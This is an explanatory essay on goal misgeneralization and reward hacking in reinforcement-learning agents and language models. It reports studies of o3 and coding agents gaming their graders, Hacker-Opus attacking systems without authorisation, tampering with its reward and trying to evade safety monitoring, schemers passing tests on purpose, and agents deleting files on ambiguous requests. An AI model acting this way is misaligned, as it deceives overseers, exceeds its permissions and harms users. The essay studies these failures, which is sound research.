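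In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent failed this way despite a correct reward function, on which it scored poorly. The boat-racing agent's reward was badly written, so it could score highly while circling in a lagoon. Langosco and colleagues, who use the term for the CoinRun result, compare the problem to the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh described, because the training levels never separated the two goals, though a new environment could have.

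The agent went for the coin much more often when coins were randomly placed in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels. That was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

Varying the training environment didn't always correct the goal so quickly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in regions of different sizes around the corner. These agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. A Bayesian learner would have discarded "go to the corner" as soon as the cheese turned up somewhere else, but training still reinforces a goal that usually leads to reward.

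Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Its rewards had not favoured colour over shape, but when the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, with no human feedback that could have misled it.

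Researchers infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, so they face the same ambiguity as anyone inferring a person's goal. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. However, the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave the highest values to positions beside the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so "the agent's goal" only roughly described the system.

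### Keeping both goals in play

An agent could instead keep both explanations of its rewards and find out which is right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on the same game. They first trained an agent in the ordinary way, with every coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent then explored 50 levels with coins in other places, but received no information about rewards there. An algorithm compared the new scenes with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

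A person can look at two pictures, each showing a scene that scores highly under one candidate reward function, and pick the right one. This choice supplies one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward function, compared with 200 million steps of original training. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
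|---|---|
| Keeps moving right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidates | 65.4% |
| Maximises the candidate that a person picked | 71.7% |

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so the first row is the right baseline. The ordinary agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Unlike the ordinary agent, the agent that knew which candidate goal was right would turn back for a coin it had passed.

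Averaging works fairly well here because the two goals hardly conflict. An agent can usually get the coin and then reach the end of the level. The kitchen robot has a harder choice, since it can't both hide a dish and leave it out to dry.

The proprietary algorithm had to produce the right candidate before anyone could choose it. An ensemble of ordinary agents might not contain the right candidate, because all its members could learn to go right. Armstrong and colleagues place their algorithm among diversification methods, which push models to rely on different features. One such method, DivDis, trains a single network with several outputs and penalises it when their predictions on new, unlabelled data are related. CoinRun had one obvious ambiguity, which one bit of information resolved, but a household could present hundreds, and a person would have to judge pictures in which the relevant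 difference might be hard to see.

### Predicting which goal training will favour

Developers would have less need to ask if they could predict which goal their training would produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object, such as a red cross, had a colour and a shape. Some agents learned to find one object, while others went through a second stage with a different object. In some versions, the maze also contained a distractor that earned no reward. The agents went through 190 different courses of training in total.

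Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that had never been goals in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted for each agent on three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicts the agent's preference in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

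Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent had also followed colour. Neither colour nor shape seems to take priority in general, and the outcome depends on the particular features and probably on the network.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went for blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature in the second stage. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

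Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with ten numbers w, and simulates how training changes them. The value of an object is

value = φ · S w

- φ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others.
- S is a fixed table, the same for every agent, that describes how readily training on one feature affects the value of each feature.

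The simulated agent chooses each object with a probability proportional to exp(value), and reaching neither object counts as an option with a value of 0. Training on a goal without a distractor changes w in the direction Sᵀφ until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. Training on red crosses therefore does little to lower the value of blue diamonds, so old goals persist. If red is already valuable, a red cross also starts closer to the target, so the agent learns to value crosses less than it otherwise would.

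For example, an agent trained only on red crosses might be put in a maze with a blue cross and a red ring. With the fitted numbers, the formula predicts that it will reach the cross first about 58 per cent of the time, the ring first 9 per cent, and neither 33 per cent.

For 87.7 per cent of pairs across the whole data set, again excluding near-ties, the method correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which an agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.0 per cent. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3 and 71.7 per cent on the same two measures. A version that used every stage but not their order did almost as well as the full method.

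These percentages describe data that Brown and Young used to fit the method's 57 parameters, but the method seems to predict new data about as well. Its average prediction error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.151 on the fitted data and 0.153 on held-out courses of training, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the method also predicted the behavior of agents with two stages much better than chance.

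The result suggests that how training resolves an ambiguity can be regular enough to predict. Predicting it still requires a list of features that might matter, and Brown and Young designed their mazes around such a list. They tested one kind of network in one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, which is trained in many stages on far more varied tasks.

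### Language models that pursue the score

Developers train language models on tasks that can be scored automatically, such as programming. A model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task as intended. This is called *reward hacking*. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports how often this happened in its tests. An early version of OpenAI's o3 did it in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large collection of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, although the tasks were also harder. METR thinks it may have missed many cases.

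Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no way of knowing what its designers wanted, o3 could often tell what its users wanted. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. In another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR thinks the model may have realised that the situation was contrived.

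*EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. It found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and some kind of misaligned behaviour by those two and Google's Gemini CLI.

The ambiguity in reward hacking is about what the model learned to value, rather than what the user meant. During training, doing the task and getting a high score usually went together, and when they didn't, the model was rewarded for the score. Reward hacking therefore shows that the model has not learned to do only what users intend, but it does not show which goal the model is pursuing. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores in its tests, and interprets the behaviour as carried over from training.

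### Several motives behind the same behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) systematically sets out what goals such a model might have. It starts from an idea similar to Turner's objection that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Mallen and Shlegeris call these computations *cognitive patterns* and ask which ones produce behavior that causes training to strengthen them.

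Suppose a coding task has ten tests, one of which mistakenly requires the wrong output. A model whose goal is to do what the developers intended writes correct code and passes nine. A model whose goal is to get reward or to make tests pass will pass all ten. A model whose goal is power in the distant future also passes all ten if it complies in order to get through training. Training strengthens these three goals equally, and more than the intended one.

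Mallen and Shlegeris group the motives that training favours most into three categories. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or want influence over the model's later behaviour as an end in itself. *Schemers* want that influence as a means to some long-term goal. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower aims that together earn a high reward. All three behave alike in training, but developers might be able to tell some of them apart by openly and credibly offering reward for harmful or useless work.

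| What the model is after | When developers offer reward for bad work | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Takes the offer | Probably keeps doing what it thinks earns reward |
| Influence over the model's later behaviour | Declines, to avoid retraining | Probably behaves well enough to stay in use |
| A long-term goal | Probably declines, to avoid retraining | Tries to gain power |
| A mixture of narrow aims | Depends on the aims | Depends on the aims |

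The offer exposes a model that wants reward but may not expose a schemer, which has a reason to pass the test. If developers discard every model that fails, they may be selecting for good motives or for competent schemers.

When several motives earn the same reward, the outcome depends on which ones a network tends to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris describe considerations that favour different motives. A single general motive may be simpler to represent than a long list of narrow ones. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which might make schemers more likely. A commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. Narrow habits take less reasoning than either scheming or seeking reward, so training may favour them for speed. The model's earlier training on human text also affects which motives it learns. Many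 models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, so training never reinforces them.

A kludge can include motives that operate only in some situations. Mallen and Shlegeris cite work in which Anthropic researchers produced a model that was motivated to reward hack when writing code but behaved well in conversation.

A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that the motive behind reward hacking matters more than the hacking. A more capable model that wanted reward would look for ways to get it that never came up in training, while a model with a collection of habits tuned to its training tasks would be unlikely to pursue such strategies competently. The post also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own aims, which might be the main influence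 on them.

Mallen and Shlegeris add that their approach would be of little help if each step of training depended heavily on the steps before it. For example, a model punished early for a crude trick might never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Brown and Young's mazes provide some evidence on this. The agents' histories clearly mattered, but the order of events added little to the predictions.

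### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to separate the motives is to change what a model believes about its grader, meaning whatever scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, summarise the method of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained the model further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treat a claim about the grader as true. They didn't put the claim in the prompt because models can be suspicious of what they read there.

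They made two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, called a list comprehension, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents implied the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of list comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

If the first copy used list comprehensions in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 20 per cent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. Two copies were needed to rule out the possibility that the documents had merely made list comprehensions more familiar, which would have increased their use in both copies and left the gap near zero.

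By this measure, late versions of o3 from the training run without safety training favoured the grader more than early versions did. When the documents set users, developers and a fictional law against one another, the gaps stayed small. The training made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Late in training, whether it kept its promise depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded than it had early on.

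To check the measure, the researchers applied it to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and to a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The gap was 33 points for the original and 86 for the reward hacker. A second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression that its training had instilled reward hacking less strongly.

These results are hard to explain if the late version of o3 had only learned fixed habits, because the two copies had the same training history until the documents changed their beliefs. But the measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The tested versions also came from an unusual training run, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about models that have had safety training.

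### Rewarding the wrong behaviour on purpose

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, examined what happens when a company does little to prevent reward hacking. At Anthropic, they trained a model the size of the company's Opus models, which they call Hacker-Opus, on 80 real training environments they knew a model could exploit.

Hacker-Opus learned to exploit the environments, and the behaviour spread to other situations. In simulations, it attacked computer systems without authorisation, even some that it had described as real and belonging to outsiders, to get test answers. It was willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to get round safety monitoring. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The version it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks in the same simulations, which suggests that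 the training caused them.

However, the model appeared aligned wherever there was no clear grader or no way to earn reward by misbehaving, so ordinary tests of its conduct would have given little warning. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current episode.

Turner's rubbish-collecting robot had no reason to press its own reward button, but Hacker-Opus was willing to do something similar. Turner's account better fits CoinRun, where training produced an agent that simply moved to the right.

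### Acting on ambiguous instructions

An agent that works on a user's computer often has to interpret an incomplete request. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 90 tasks designed to show whether they would pursue a request regardless of context, safety or feasibility. Thirty of the tasks were ambiguous or left out important details. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies up a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name and ran it without opening it, which deleted all the files.

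On the ambiguous tasks, the models set out to act on an unsafe guess 74.0 per cent of the time on average, and fully carried it out 42.6 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4 set out to act on such a guess least often (56.7 per cent), and DeepSeek-R1 most often (90.0 per cent). Across all 90 tasks, the models showed what the researchers call *blind goal-directedness* 80.8 per cent of the time.

Newer models were not consistently more careful. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 86.6 per cent on the ambiguous tasks, against 80.0 per cent for the older GPT-4.1, a difference of only two tasks out of 30. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to the agents people use now.

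The rates also don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers revised the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. Another language model judged the results, and it agreed with human judges 93.75 per cent of the time on a sample of 48 runs.

An agent that calculated the value of information would open both scripts before running either, since looking takes a moment and a wrong guess could destroy everything in the folder. Some agents did better when told to pause and reflect before each step, which reduced GPT-4.1's overall rate from 84.4 to 44.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4's from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent. In other cases, an agent wrote that an action was unsafe, suggested a safer one, and then took the unsafe action anyway. An agent therefore needs to act on its doubts as well as recognise that a request is ambiguous.

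### What this means for the six premises

Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns an agent that reasons about where its reward comes from, tests its ideas and then takes lasting control of the reward signal. The CoinRun agent is poor evidence for or against this argument, because nothing suggests that it had any concept of reward. Language models come closer to reasoning about where their reward comes from. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a late training version of a model is asked for a random odd number, but the request comes with stray text describing a grader that rewards even ones, and the model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

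The same example suggests that such systems don't take the distal model for granted, whereas Cohen's chess agent would. But following a grader is not quite the same as adopting the proximal model, because a system could try to please its grader without wanting to control the number the grader sends. Hacker-Opus's willingness to tamper with its reward is stronger evidence for the proximal model, although its developers had trained it in environments that rewarded cheating.

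The premise about rational planning is less well supported. The agents that ran an unknown script did not weigh the value of inspecting it first, and an agent with this habit might never run the test that distinguishes the two models of its reward. This could change as agents improve, and the effect of a simple instruction to reflect suggests that part of the problem is easy to fix.

Hacker-Opus also seems to have had a short horizon, which would remove its reason to seek lasting control of its reward. Such an agent can still do harm within the episode, as the attacks showed. But the attacks were simulated, so they don't show whether such an agent could gain lasting control or defeat people who tried to stop it.

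A model can also come to seek reward without any of the reasoning Cohen describes. In Mallen and Shlegeris's account, training can strengthen reward-seeking because it earns high reward, even if the model never compares or tests hypotheses. Evidence that models seek reward therefore doesn't confirm the first four premises, and showing that one of those premises is false wouldn't make reward-seeking unlikely.

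A more direct experiment would train an agent on tasks where the reported score always matched the true result, then give it an easy way to make them differ. The researchers could record whether the agent did so, and whether what it learned changed which of the two it pursued afterwards.
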